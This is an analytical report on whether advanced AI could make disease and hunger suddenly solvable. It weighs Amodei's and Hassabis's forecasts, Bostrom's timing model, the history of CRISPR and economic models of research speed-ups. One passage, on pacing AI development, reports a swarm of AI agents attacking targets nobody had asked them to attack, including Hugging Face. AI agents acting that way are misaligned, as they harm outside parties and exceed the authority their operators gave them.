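# Could advanced AI make disease and hunger suddenly solvable?

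## What is claimed, and the five things it needs

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) expect AI systems to take over much of scientific research within a few years, and cures for most diseases to follow soon after. This hope goes back at least to 2010, when DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought in 2014, started with a two-step business plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled the plan in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, have since predicted when the second step will happen. If they are right, problems that generations of researchers have failed to solve are about to become tractable, meaning solvable with the effort, money and time that people would actually spend on them. The change would also be an inflection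 point, meaning a lasting jump, within a few years, in the rate at which problems get solved.

### The claim in late 2026

Amodei, a biophysicist by training, has made the claim several times in recent months, in slightly different words. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". In a post on X quoted by Mint, he thought it would be possible to cure most human disease on the same timetable, "as crazy as it may sound". By November he had replaced "could" with "will", saying in a video quoted in Financial Express's *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

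The November version is much stronger. A cure can exist for decades while people go on dying of the disease, so "possible to cure" and "relics of the past" are separate predictions. Anthropic also made the video for investors, shortly before it sold shares to the public, which is a reason to trust it somewhat less. Amodei was more careful earlier in the year, when he shared a stage with drug company executives. He did not expect AI to transform biology within two years and said that it "may" do so a decade from now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *"Claude Science", an Upgraded Model to Speed Up Medical Research*. In July he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.

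Hassabis has been saying similar things for longer. In a 2025 interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he said an end to all disease was "within reach", perhaps within the next decade or so, as quoted in the Hindustan Times article *AI could end all diseases in the next 10 years*. He also said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. He repeated the estimate at Stanford in June 2026. On curing cancer, he spoke of "hard things, but not impossible things" in a later profile, Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His estimate of months or weeks covers only drug discovery, which is one part of getting a drug to patients, and several heads of drug companies reject the timetables outright.

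These claims, which give dates, are about disease. The claims about hunger are vaguer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts poverty reduction among the benefits he foresees, and Hassabis mentions work on the proteins of crops that must cope with a changing climate. In both cases, the reasoning is that scientists have not solved the problem, AI will supply far more scientific thought, and so the problem should become solvable.

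### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who expect a sudden change may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most common claim is that AI would speed up discovery. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecast that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. IBTimes UK describes this as a speed-up of at least ten times. Advances that used to come once a decade would come about once a year, in one disease after another rather than all on one day.

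A crossed threshold is more local, taking one field from mostly unsolved to mostly solved while neighbouring fields progress as before. Hassabis's favourite example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the functions in living cells. He said at Stanford that laboratories had needed about 50 years to determine some 150,000 structures, and that a single one often took years. AlphaFold predicts a structure in seconds, and DeepMind later released about 200 million predictions.

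Another possibility is a delayed wave. Suppose that in 2029 AI systems propose a thousand good candidate drugs (substances chosen for testing in people but not yet shown to work), and that each needs eight years of testing. Patients would notice almost nothing until 2037, then a great deal at once. Latency is the time one project takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of projects that finish each year. AI could multiply medicine's throughput without changing its latency, provided that hospitals could find the patients for a thousand trials. A lack of new cures in 2032 would be strong evidence against a higher rate of finished treatments, but hardly any evidence against a delayed wave.

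### From an unsolved problem to a solved one

Amodei's father died of hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver, only a few years before the arrival of drugs such as sofosbuvir, which cure around 95 per cent of patients (Business Today, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*). A cure like this passes through five steps.

It starts with an idea, here that a molecule might jam the enzyme the virus uses to copy itself. Experiments in cells and animals then test whether the idea works in living tissue. Next, chemists have to make a product that a patient can swallow, that reaches the liver, does little harm elsewhere and is the same in every batch. The fourth step is proof in people, which comes from clinical trials. The last is delivery to the people who need it, which requires approval, money, manufacture, transport, staff and trust. Farming follows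 the same sequence, with a seed instead of a pill and several seasons of field trials instead of clinical trials.

Proof in people normally takes three rounds of trials.

- **Phase 1** is about safety. Researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, begin with low doses, and watch how the body handles it and what side effects appear.
- **Phase 2** looks for signs that the drug works. It usually involves up to a few hundred patients who have the disease, and it helps to settle the dose.
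- **Phase 3** supplies the proof. Hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the new drug or a comparison (a placebo or the standard treatment), and chance decides who gets which. With large groups formed by lot, the drug itself becomes the likeliest explanation for any clear difference between them.

How long this takes depends on the disease. Researchers can tell within months whether an antiviral drug has cleared the virus. A drug meant to slow Alzheimer's takes longer to test because patients decline slowly.

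Drug company leaders put the whole path at 10 to 12 years, according to NDTV, and say that testing and regulatory review take up most of it. The prediction of "less than a decade" was made in November 2026, so it would have to come true before November 2036. At the present pace, a drug that an AI system first proposes in 2028 would reach patients around 2038 or later. Even if finding the molecule took no time, most of the wait would remain. So unless the cures are already in the pipeline, faster discovery alone cannot make the prediction come true, and testing would have to become much shorter too.

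### The argument in five premises

Amodei and Hassabis make their case informally, but it can be restated as an argument with five premises. The rest of this report refers to the premises by number.

1. AI becomes able to do research across fields.
2. It does so quickly, within a few years.
3. Thinking is what mainly limits the problem.
4. People and AI systems can speed up or avoid the remaining steps, such as experiments, data collection and trials.
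5. The solutions reach the people who need them.

Premises 1 and 2 are about AI itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his definition of "powerful AI" as a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works on its own for hours, days or weeks, can direct experiments and operate laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could be one or two years away, though possibly a good deal further. He reasons that AI has improved smoothly for a decade as developers added computing power, and now writes much of the code for its own successors. Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. He expects it within two to three years, according to the profile in Mint. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five.

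Premise 3 can be true of one problem and false of another, depending on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task goes when more or better thinking goes into it and all else stays the same. The returns are high for a mathematician stuck on a proof but close to zero for a nurse whose clinic has run out of pills. Where some other step is the bottleneck, meaning that it limits the whole result however much the rest improves, a million extra geniuses may change very little.

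Amodei grants part of this. His definition of powerful AI allows that the physical world's response time may limit the system. At Davos in January 2025 he named "the physical world and limits on human institutions" as the main constraints on AI's benefits (Observer, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans*, 2025), and he added that new medicines would still have to go through clinical trials. Premises 4 and 5 cover these constraints. Both sides accept that they exist, so the serious disagreement is over how far they will loosen.

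The full claim needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of all five holding at about 33 per cent. The true figure could be higher because the premises are not really independent. For example, an AI good enough to satisfy premise 1 might also design quicker trials. Weaker claims need fewer premises. Faster discovery requires the first three and enough of the fourth to keep laboratories supplied. The existence of a cure requires the first four, and only the disappearance of a disease requires the fifth as well.

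### What hangs on the answer

How fast to build AI is already a political question, and the promise of cures is one of the main arguments against going slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quantifies that argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He writes that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that an AI far beyond human ability might prevent most of those deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would also be at risk without it.

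In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. When Bostrom allows the launch to be delayed while safety research lowers the risk, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. The delay is short when safety work goes very fast, because the risk soon falls, and also when it goes very slowly, because waiting barely lowers the risk.

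The 97 per cent depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, which would leave people with 60 years to live instead of 40. The same calculation then gives an acceptable risk of one third. That is still startlingly high, but the drop shows how much the case for haste depends on premises 3 to 5. In the model, death rates also fall as soon as the launch succeeds, with no time for trials or delivery.

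If every cure comes eight years after the AI that finds it, delaying the AI by a year still delays every cure by a year. Waiting does little harm when something other than thinking determines when a treatment reaches patients. If a shortage of clinics would hold a treatment back until 2040 anyway, patients lose nothing when the AI arrives in 2031 instead of 2030.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He says in the opening note to the online version that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that an overall judgment of the best timeline would have to include it. Anyone who gives weight to future generations has a reason to wait longer.

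Amodei believes in the cures but still asks for a slower pace. In his September essay he gives two reasons: AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. He wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an international effort. He thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. At Bostrom's daily figure, about 124 million people would die in two years. That is the upper limit on deaths from such a delay, reached only if AI would have prevented every one of them. The two men also disagree less than they seem to, since a year or two is well within the delays that Bostrom's model often recommends.

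The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Bostrom and Amodei are both far too hasty. In *Full speed ahead*, he finds accelerationism in Bostrom's paper and in an essay by Amodei, and calls it abhorrent. In November Amodei rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. As a first small step, he said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

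Hassabis said at Stanford that he would ideally have had AGI built slowly in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it came ten years later. He thinks patients would not have had to wait, because researchers could have split off specialised systems like AlphaFold along the way and used them against disease. If that is right, much of the medical benefit does not depend on the most dangerous kind of AI, and delaying AGI would lead to far fewer deaths than Bostrom's daily figure suggests. Premise 1 would also be stronger than medicine requires. Hassabis speaks of the plan in the past tense, because chatbots made general systems commercially valuable and the companies began to race.

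## Amodei's argument that decades of medical progress could fit into ten years

Amodei made his fullest case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and his later predictions about disease mostly repeat its conclusions. He assumes, without arguing for it, that powerful AI will come reasonably soon, which grants premises 1 and 2, and asks what would happen over the following five to ten years. On what he called an aggressive timeline, the cures would arrive 7 to 12 years after he wrote the essay, between late 2031 and late 2036.

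### What would hold back a country of geniuses

Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he rejects two extreme views of what it could do. The first is that AI would improve itself and then transform the world within days or even seconds. He answers that building hardware and running experiments on living things would still take time. The second is that a shortage of data or the slowness of society already limits progress, so even superhuman intelligence would add very little. He disagrees because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would greatly speed up progress.

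To identify those problems, Amodei asks what would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful, as a shortage of planes can limit an air force with plenty of pilots. He lists five possible limits.

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose among them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, unless they got a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.
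- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets forecasters see only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow many things down, and an AI that behaved well would not break the law or hurt people to get its way.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information always costs some energy.

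Amodei expects intelligence to find ways round most of these limits eventually, though not round the laws of physics, and this is the core of his case for premise 4. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. They might also help governments to run better clinical trials. He admits that the limits would hold AI back heavily at first, and says the key question is how fast the workarounds appear and in what order. Workarounds can also take a long time to develop. Before researchers can replace an animal test with a dish of cells, they need animal experiments to show that the dish predicts what happens in the animal.

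Amodei thinks the main limits in biology are data, the speed of experiments and complexity, with human constraints mattering later, in clinical trials. The AI he has in mind does a biologist's whole job. It designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, as a professor directs graduate students, and invents new ways to measure things. It could therefore produce more and better data as well as analyse what exists. Many biologists have concluded that AI can only help with the analysis, which Amodei calls the most common misconception about his view.

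### From one discovery a year to a century in a decade

Amodei bases his argument on the idea that a tiny number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. He thinks most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a nerve cell fire by shining light on it. He also lists better microscopes, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T, a therapy that reprograms a patient's immune cells outside the body to attack a cancer. He guesses that researchers make about one such discovery a year and that together these discoveries "arguably" drive more than half of all progress in biology. If many more talented researchers could make them ten times as often, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

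He gives no source for either figure, and soon afterward he speaks of "a few discoveries per decade", which is well below one a year. The step from "half of progress" to a tenfold speed-up also needs an extra assumption. Suppose the big discoveries account for exactly half of progress and only they speed up, by a factor of ten. If the two halves simply add together, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years' worth. If every advance instead needs a big discovery followed by an equally long stretch of ordinary work, ten years bring only about 18 years' worth, because the ordinary work takes as long as before.

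Amodei gets to 100 by claiming that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries, and by having AI do the ordinary work too. He also assumes that testing a really effective drug could take about a year. His first example, CRISPR editing, shows how much the ordinary work matters. He notes that since its invention, researchers have had to keep improving its accuracy and its aim at particular cell types, and that they need all of these improvements to use it safely in people.

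Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess, and he considers higher ones. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the average rate is no higher, because experiments take time however many run at once. Suppose a cure takes six rounds of experiments, and each round takes eight months because the mice have to grow old enough to fall ill. The cure then takes four years, whether one laboratory is working on one cure or ten thousand laboratories are working on ten thousand. After one year, every project is still in its second round, but after ten years, a great many could have finished. AI might reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, but Amodei thinks some will always remain, because scientists can't deduce everything by logic and have to learn some things from failure.

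The forecast also assumes that human scientists would have cured most diseases by themselves within a century. Amodei points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that pace they would be 64 per cent lower after 50 years and 87 per cent lower after 100. He thinks a reduction of 95 per cent or more is possible, but that would take almost 150 years at the same pace. He also expects lifespans to double to 150, because life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. He grants that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood and that slowing ageing would need quite different treatments, so his lifespan forecast relies on the trend continuing without knowing what would continue it.

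In the same 2024 list, he acknowledges that some rare cancers may persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse. He went further in November 2026, saying that cancer and Alzheimer's would both be relics of the past.

### Why he thinks cleverness is the missing ingredient

The argument so far depends on whether more thinking would produce more big discoveries, which is premise 3 applied to biology. Amodei supports this premise with three observations. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. And the successful projects were often small and scrappy, sometimes afterthoughts, which suggests ingenuity mattered more than money. He adds that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on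 many at once.

Amodei returns to CRISPR twice as his example of a late discovery. He writes that scientists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes, a history that is recorded well enough to check.

### CRISPR, and what the 25 years consisted of

CRISPR is part of the immune system of many bacteria. Their DNA contains a short repeating sequence, with a different "spacer" between repeats. The spacers are mostly scraps of DNA from viruses that attacked the bacterium's ancestors. The cell copies them into RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and each copy guides a cutting protein to any virus that carries the same sequence. To edit a gene, researchers give the protein, usually Cas9, a guide that matches that gene. The protein cuts the gene, and when the cell repairs the cut, it either disables the gene or, if the researchers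 provide a template, rewrites it.

A Japanese team found the repeats in the gut bacterium *E. coli* in 1987 but attached little importance to them. Francisco Mojica, then a doctoral student in Alicante, found similar ones in a salt-marsh microbe in 1992, and spent the next ten years making wrong guesses about their purpose. His breakthrough came in August 2003 when, according to Lander (2016) in *The Heroes of CRISPR*, he copied out the spacers with a word processor and searched for each one in public DNA databases. He had tried this before without success, but the databases had grown, and this time one spacer matched a virus. By the end of the week he had checked 4,500 spacers. Only 88 resembled any known sequence, and two thirds of those matched viruses or plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria pass to one another.

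So even in 2003, 98 per cent of the spacers matched nothing. Ten years earlier, even a cleverer scientist would have had far less data to search. Mojica and Rodriguez-Valera (2016), in *The discovery of CRISPR in archaea and bacteria*, recall that very little sequence data was public between 1987 and 1995, the year researchers published the first complete genome of a free-living organism. *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants*, a later review, gives the same reason why the mystery lasted so long. An AI that could direct experiments might have guessed the answer in 1993 and asked for the right viruses to be sequenced, but it would have needed a laboratory able to sequence them. When Mojica's group found the repeats in 1992, its sequencing reactions were among the first run at the university, and few of the films were readable.

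That accounts for 16 of the 25 years, and during those years nobody could have thought of repurposing a bacterial defence, because nobody knew that it was one. Mojica and Rodriguez-Valera note that scientists still don't know what roughly 30 per cent of the proteins in each newly sequenced microbe do. In 1990 the repeats were one oddity among thousands, and a scientist would have had little reason to choose them to study, so the delay looks like a failure of imagination mainly in hindsight.

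Once Mojica had his answer, the idea of using it came quickly. In 2007, researchers at the food company Danisco and their colleagues, who wanted to protect yogurt cultures from viruses, confirmed that CRISPR gives bacteria immunity. In 2008, five years after Mojica's match, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that CRISPR targets DNA and predicted that it might work as an editing tool in other organisms. Part of those five years went to getting Mojica's paper published. Four journals rejected it, partly because he had no experimental proof, and it appeared 18 months after he drafted it.

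From 2008 to 2013 the obstacles were mostly undiscovered components and experiments that hadn't been done. Cas9 can't cut without a second small RNA. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jörg Vogel found it while using a new generation of sequencing machines to catalogue bacterial RNAs in general, and published the finding in 2011. Human cells are very different from bacteria, and as late as September 2012 experts were sceptical that the system would work in them. Feng Zhang, who published one of the first two demonstrations that it did in January 2013, had spent a year adjusting the components. Among other things, he discovered that the Cas9 from one bacterium clumped together in part of the cell nucleus, while the Cas9 from another spread out well.

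Even so, better thinking would have saved some time. Zhang first heard of CRISPR at a talk in February 2011, more than two years after Marraffini and Sontheimer published their prediction. He read the whole literature in a hotel room and, according to Lander, had a weak effect in human cells by April. An AI that reads every paper would probably have made the connection sooner. The April date deserves some caution, because Lander headed Zhang's institute when he wrote the article. MIT Technology Review's *A Scientist's Contested History of CRISPR* (2016) noted that readers might think it favoured one side of a patent dispute.

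At a rough guess, faster thinking might have saved five of these 25 years, while a tenfold speed-up would have saved more than 22. The best argument for Amodei's view is that the databases are no longer small. Mojica's decisive search took a week once the data existed, and a million AI systems could run every search of that kind on everything scientists have sequenced since. More intelligence may help most just after scientists have gathered a lot of new data.

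### Few people, small projects and a list of winners

The history of CRISPR only partly supports the observation that few people make the big discoveries. Lander credits about a dozen scientists, and Zhang had already helped develop optogenetics, another item on Amodei's list. But several groups repeatedly made the same discovery at about the same time. Three teams independently traced the spacers to foreign DNA and published in 2005, and two showed in 2012 that they could direct Cas9 to cut DNA in a test tube. When that happens, an earlier result or a new instrument has probably just made the discovery possible, and a shortage of rare talent probably wasn't what had delayed it.

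The observation about small projects seems to fit better, but Mojica's search cost almost nothing only because other people had paid for the sequencing. He had turned to computer searches because his university had hardly any money or laboratory space for him. Lander notes that the discoveries of the repeats, their function and the second RNA all came from exploring large sets of genetic data.

A list of successes can also mislead. Suppose 10,000 small projects each have one chance in a thousand of a major discovery, and ten huge projects each have one chance in five. The small projects would produce about ten discoveries and the huge ones about two, even though each huge project is 200 times more likely to succeed. Repeat winners may owe their later discoveries partly to the money and students that the first one brought them. Nobody keeps a comparable list of brilliant ideas that failed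 in the laboratory. A fair test would choose a set of promising leads in advance and track all of them, including the failures.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a direct reply to Amodei, McCarty argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are biophysical rather than computational. Biologists can't reliably predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a given plant gene, so they have to test it, and the routine work of copying DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. He quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better data before AI can do much of what Amodei hopes.

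Some of his remedies are the kind of inventions Amodei expects AI to speed up, such as cheaper DNA synthesis, or replacing *E. coli*, which doubles every 20 minutes, with a microbe that doubles in under ten. The two men largely agree about what slows biology down, but disagree about whether AI can help remove those limits from the start or biologists must first remove many of them without it.

### The objection that he is too cautious

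Other critics think Amodei expects far too little. His scenario has a million AI systems, somewhat smarter than the smartest people, working for five to ten years, and these critics say he gives no reason why AI would stop improving at that level. Those systems could presumably build much smarter ones, along with the robots and power stations to go with them. Robots alone might speed up experiments tenfold. The critics also doubt that anyone could be confident a bottleneck has no way around it, since AI would put more thought into finding one than humanity has ever put into anything.

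Amodei says in a footnote that he thinks AI will probably build more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish as other limits take over. In another footnote, he says the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

This leaves a gap in his argument. For the speed-up to reach tenfold and stop near there, returns to intelligence have to stay high up to a million geniuses and fall soon afterwards. Amodei doesn't explain why they would fall at that point, and his belief that intelligence can get round other limits suggests that they might fall later. The critics' argument has a gap too, because being unable to rule out a shortcut doesn't mean that one exists. Even if AI got round nine bottlenecks out of ten, the tenth could still limit the speed of progress, a possibility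 that economists have included in formal growth models.

### Less confidence about poverty

Amodei says he is less confident about poverty than about biology, because economies are very complex and much more constrained by people. He names corruption, weak institutions and distrust of effective treatments as obstacles. He doubts that even a very capable AI could plan a whole economy, or that governments should let it try. He is also more tentative about his hopes for food, including a second Green Revolution.

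Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20 per cent a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late 20th century. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At 20 per cent a year, his starting figure of about $2,000 per person would grow to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the ten-year figure comes close to China's present income.

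Amodei is more hopeful about getting medicine to poor countries, partly because some measures require very little from the people they protect. Health workers have to treat malaria every time someone catches it, whereas a one-dose vaccine would require a single visit and releasing altered mosquitoes might require none. Even so, he guesses that only about half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of its arrival.

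## How much faster research goes when thinking becomes cheap

Economists have long studied how employing more researchers affects progress, and two recent papers use their equations to estimate what AI might add. One estimates that a huge supply of artificial researchers would bring a century of technological progress within ten years. The other estimates that even infinitely productive machines would raise output only modestly while people still have to do much of the work. Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper assumes about how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else.

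### 600 times the effort for ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. Research effort here means the total thinking work that people and AI put into research, counted in human-researcher equivalents. The two authors, who wrote the paper for the research organisation Forethought, use a standard equation called an idea production function:

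growth rate of A = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, measured by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and equipment. S is research effort, and α is a scaling constant. The exponents λ and β stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

Economists call one of them "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the speed of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ to be 0.75, a value that Bloom and other economists have used, so 100 times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast. The other is "fishing out". Researchers find the easy ideas first, and each further advance takes more work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4 for this effect. It has been large: the effective number of researchers in the world rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while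 technology kept improving at roughly the same rate.

With research effort growing by 4 per cent a year, its recent average, technology in this model improves by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. Over a century that multiplies A by about 3.5. To get the same result in a decade, technology has to improve ten times as fast. Because of the duplicated work, effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. That achieves the tenfold speed only for a moment, because the easy ideas now run out ten times as fast. To keep up the pace, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620 times. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, a numerical check in the paper shows that it has to roughly double every year, a total increase of about 1,000 times.

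The requirement may be lower for AI. Ekerdt and Wu, two economists whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, attribute about half of the apparent duplication to research recruiting less able people as it expands. Adding copies of a good AI system would not lower average ability in this way, so λ might be closer to 1. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the value Bloom and colleagues pair with it, the requirement drops from 620 to about 290.

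### How much effort AI might supply

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the computing power needed to run AI of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run it was growing 2.5-fold. If both trends held, the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. Their projection starts when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together, which they expect within two decades and think could happen within a few years.

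In the paper's conservative scenario, companies can no longer increase the computing power they use to train models, and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, which makes it about ten million times larger after ten years. (The paper later gives ten billion, but ten fivefold increases come to just under ten million.) According to its equation, this would bring more than 300 years of progress in a decade. The aggressive scenario adds a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software without extra hardware. Effort then grows 25-fold a year and ends up about 100 trillion times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour, computing power and data that could weaken such a loop.

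Even the conservative projection is 10,000 times more than the model requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse could therefore be badly wrong about the growth of AI and still reach the same conclusion, as long as research effort at least doubled every year. The equation itself is a weaker part of their argument, because economists fitted it to a period in which research effort rose about twentyfold, and the conservative scenario applies it to a ten-million-fold rise.

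In a note crediting the economist Phil Trammell, the paper tries a curve on which every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount of speed. The curve matches the original equation at today's level of effort and excludes fishing out. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, compared with almost 180,000 times on the original curve, also without fishing out. The new curve describes the past poorly, since it implies no progress when effort was a quarter of what it is now. But the paper offers it for a future in which AI has already done all the research that can be done in parallel, and most of what remains is waiting for one experiment after another. A 13-fold speedup is barely enough to fit a century of progress into a decade, and fishing out would reduce it. The paper concedes that in this case its conclusion "no longer seems clear".

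### Can thinking replace a laboratory?

Research also needs manual work, equipment and experiments. In another note, MacAskill and Moorhouse model research effort as S = C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical inputs. They chose 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of American spending on research and development. If laboratories don't grow at all, the initial jump in thinking has to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and thinking has to grow by 57 per cent a year afterwards instead of 40. Over the decade, thinking has to reach about 7,400 times today's level. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000, which is still far below ten million.

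Because this version of the formula multiplies thinking by physical inputs, it makes the strong assumption that enough thinking can compensate for any shortage of laboratories. With the same incubators and mice, ten million times the thinking counts as nearly 80,000 times the research effort.

Economists express such assumptions with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to another, the ratio in which people use the two shifts by σ per cent. In the formula above σ equals 1, and output can grow without limit even if only one input does. When σ is below 1, every input is essential. A bakery with unlimited flour but only one oven can make a little more bread by baking flatter loaves, but the oven still limits its output.

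### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the economy with an elasticity below 1. They treat all production, including the production of ideas, as a set of interdependent tasks, and call the bottlenecks among them weak links.

Suppose a team needs 100 hours for each project, and a share s of those hours goes on thinking. If AI does the thinking instantly and for free, 100 × (1 − s) hours remain, so the same team completes 1/(1 − s) times as many projects. Output doubles if thinking is half of the work and rises tenfold if it is 90 per cent. Amodei's tenfold speed-up would therefore require AI to remove 90 per cent of the work, either by doing it or by making it unnecessary.

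The same result follows from the general formula for output Y made from tasks Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

When σ is 1/2, this becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, and each term's share of the total equals that task's share of the cost. If AI makes the output of a task with share s infinite, that task's term becomes zero and 1/Y falls to (1 − s) times its old value, so Y rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For other values of σ, Jones and Tonetti raise 1/(1 − s) to the power σ/(1 − σ). Their main value of σ is 0.3, which makes the gains smaller.

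All of that assumes the people whose tasks AI takes over don't help with the remaining tasks. If they do, the power becomes 1/(1 − σ) and the gains are considerably larger.

| Share of the work that becomes free | Freed workers don't help with the rest (σ = 0.3) | Simple rule, 1/(1 − s) | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
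| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 27 times |

The last column can exceed the simple rule because an elasticity of 0.3 still lets calculation replace some other work. For example, a chemist with unlimited calculation may need to make fewer molecules. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the same ceiling for research in which AI can do some tasks and people must do the others. Even unlimited computing power yields a finite amount of research, and the limit depends on the share of tasks that still need people.

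Jones and Tonetti apply the first of these rules to the American economy. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of output, so infinitely productive software would make the country about 2 per cent richer with σ at 1/2, and less with σ at 0.3. They also consider the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of output. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that the computer on every desk has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive because they still have to decide what to calculate.

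### A drug that takes twelve years

A drug programme might take 12 years, with four spent finding and preparing the molecule and eight on trials. If AI eliminated those first four years, the programme would take eight years and be 1.5 times as fast. If researchers could also halve the trial time, it would take four years and be three times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would leave a little over 14 months for everything, close to the year that Amodei assumes for testing a really effective drug.

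The right-hand column of the table doesn't apply here. Chemists freed from other work can help run a trial, but a trial that needs to follow patients for five years will still take five years. Whether researchers could learn the same things from shorter trials is a separate question.

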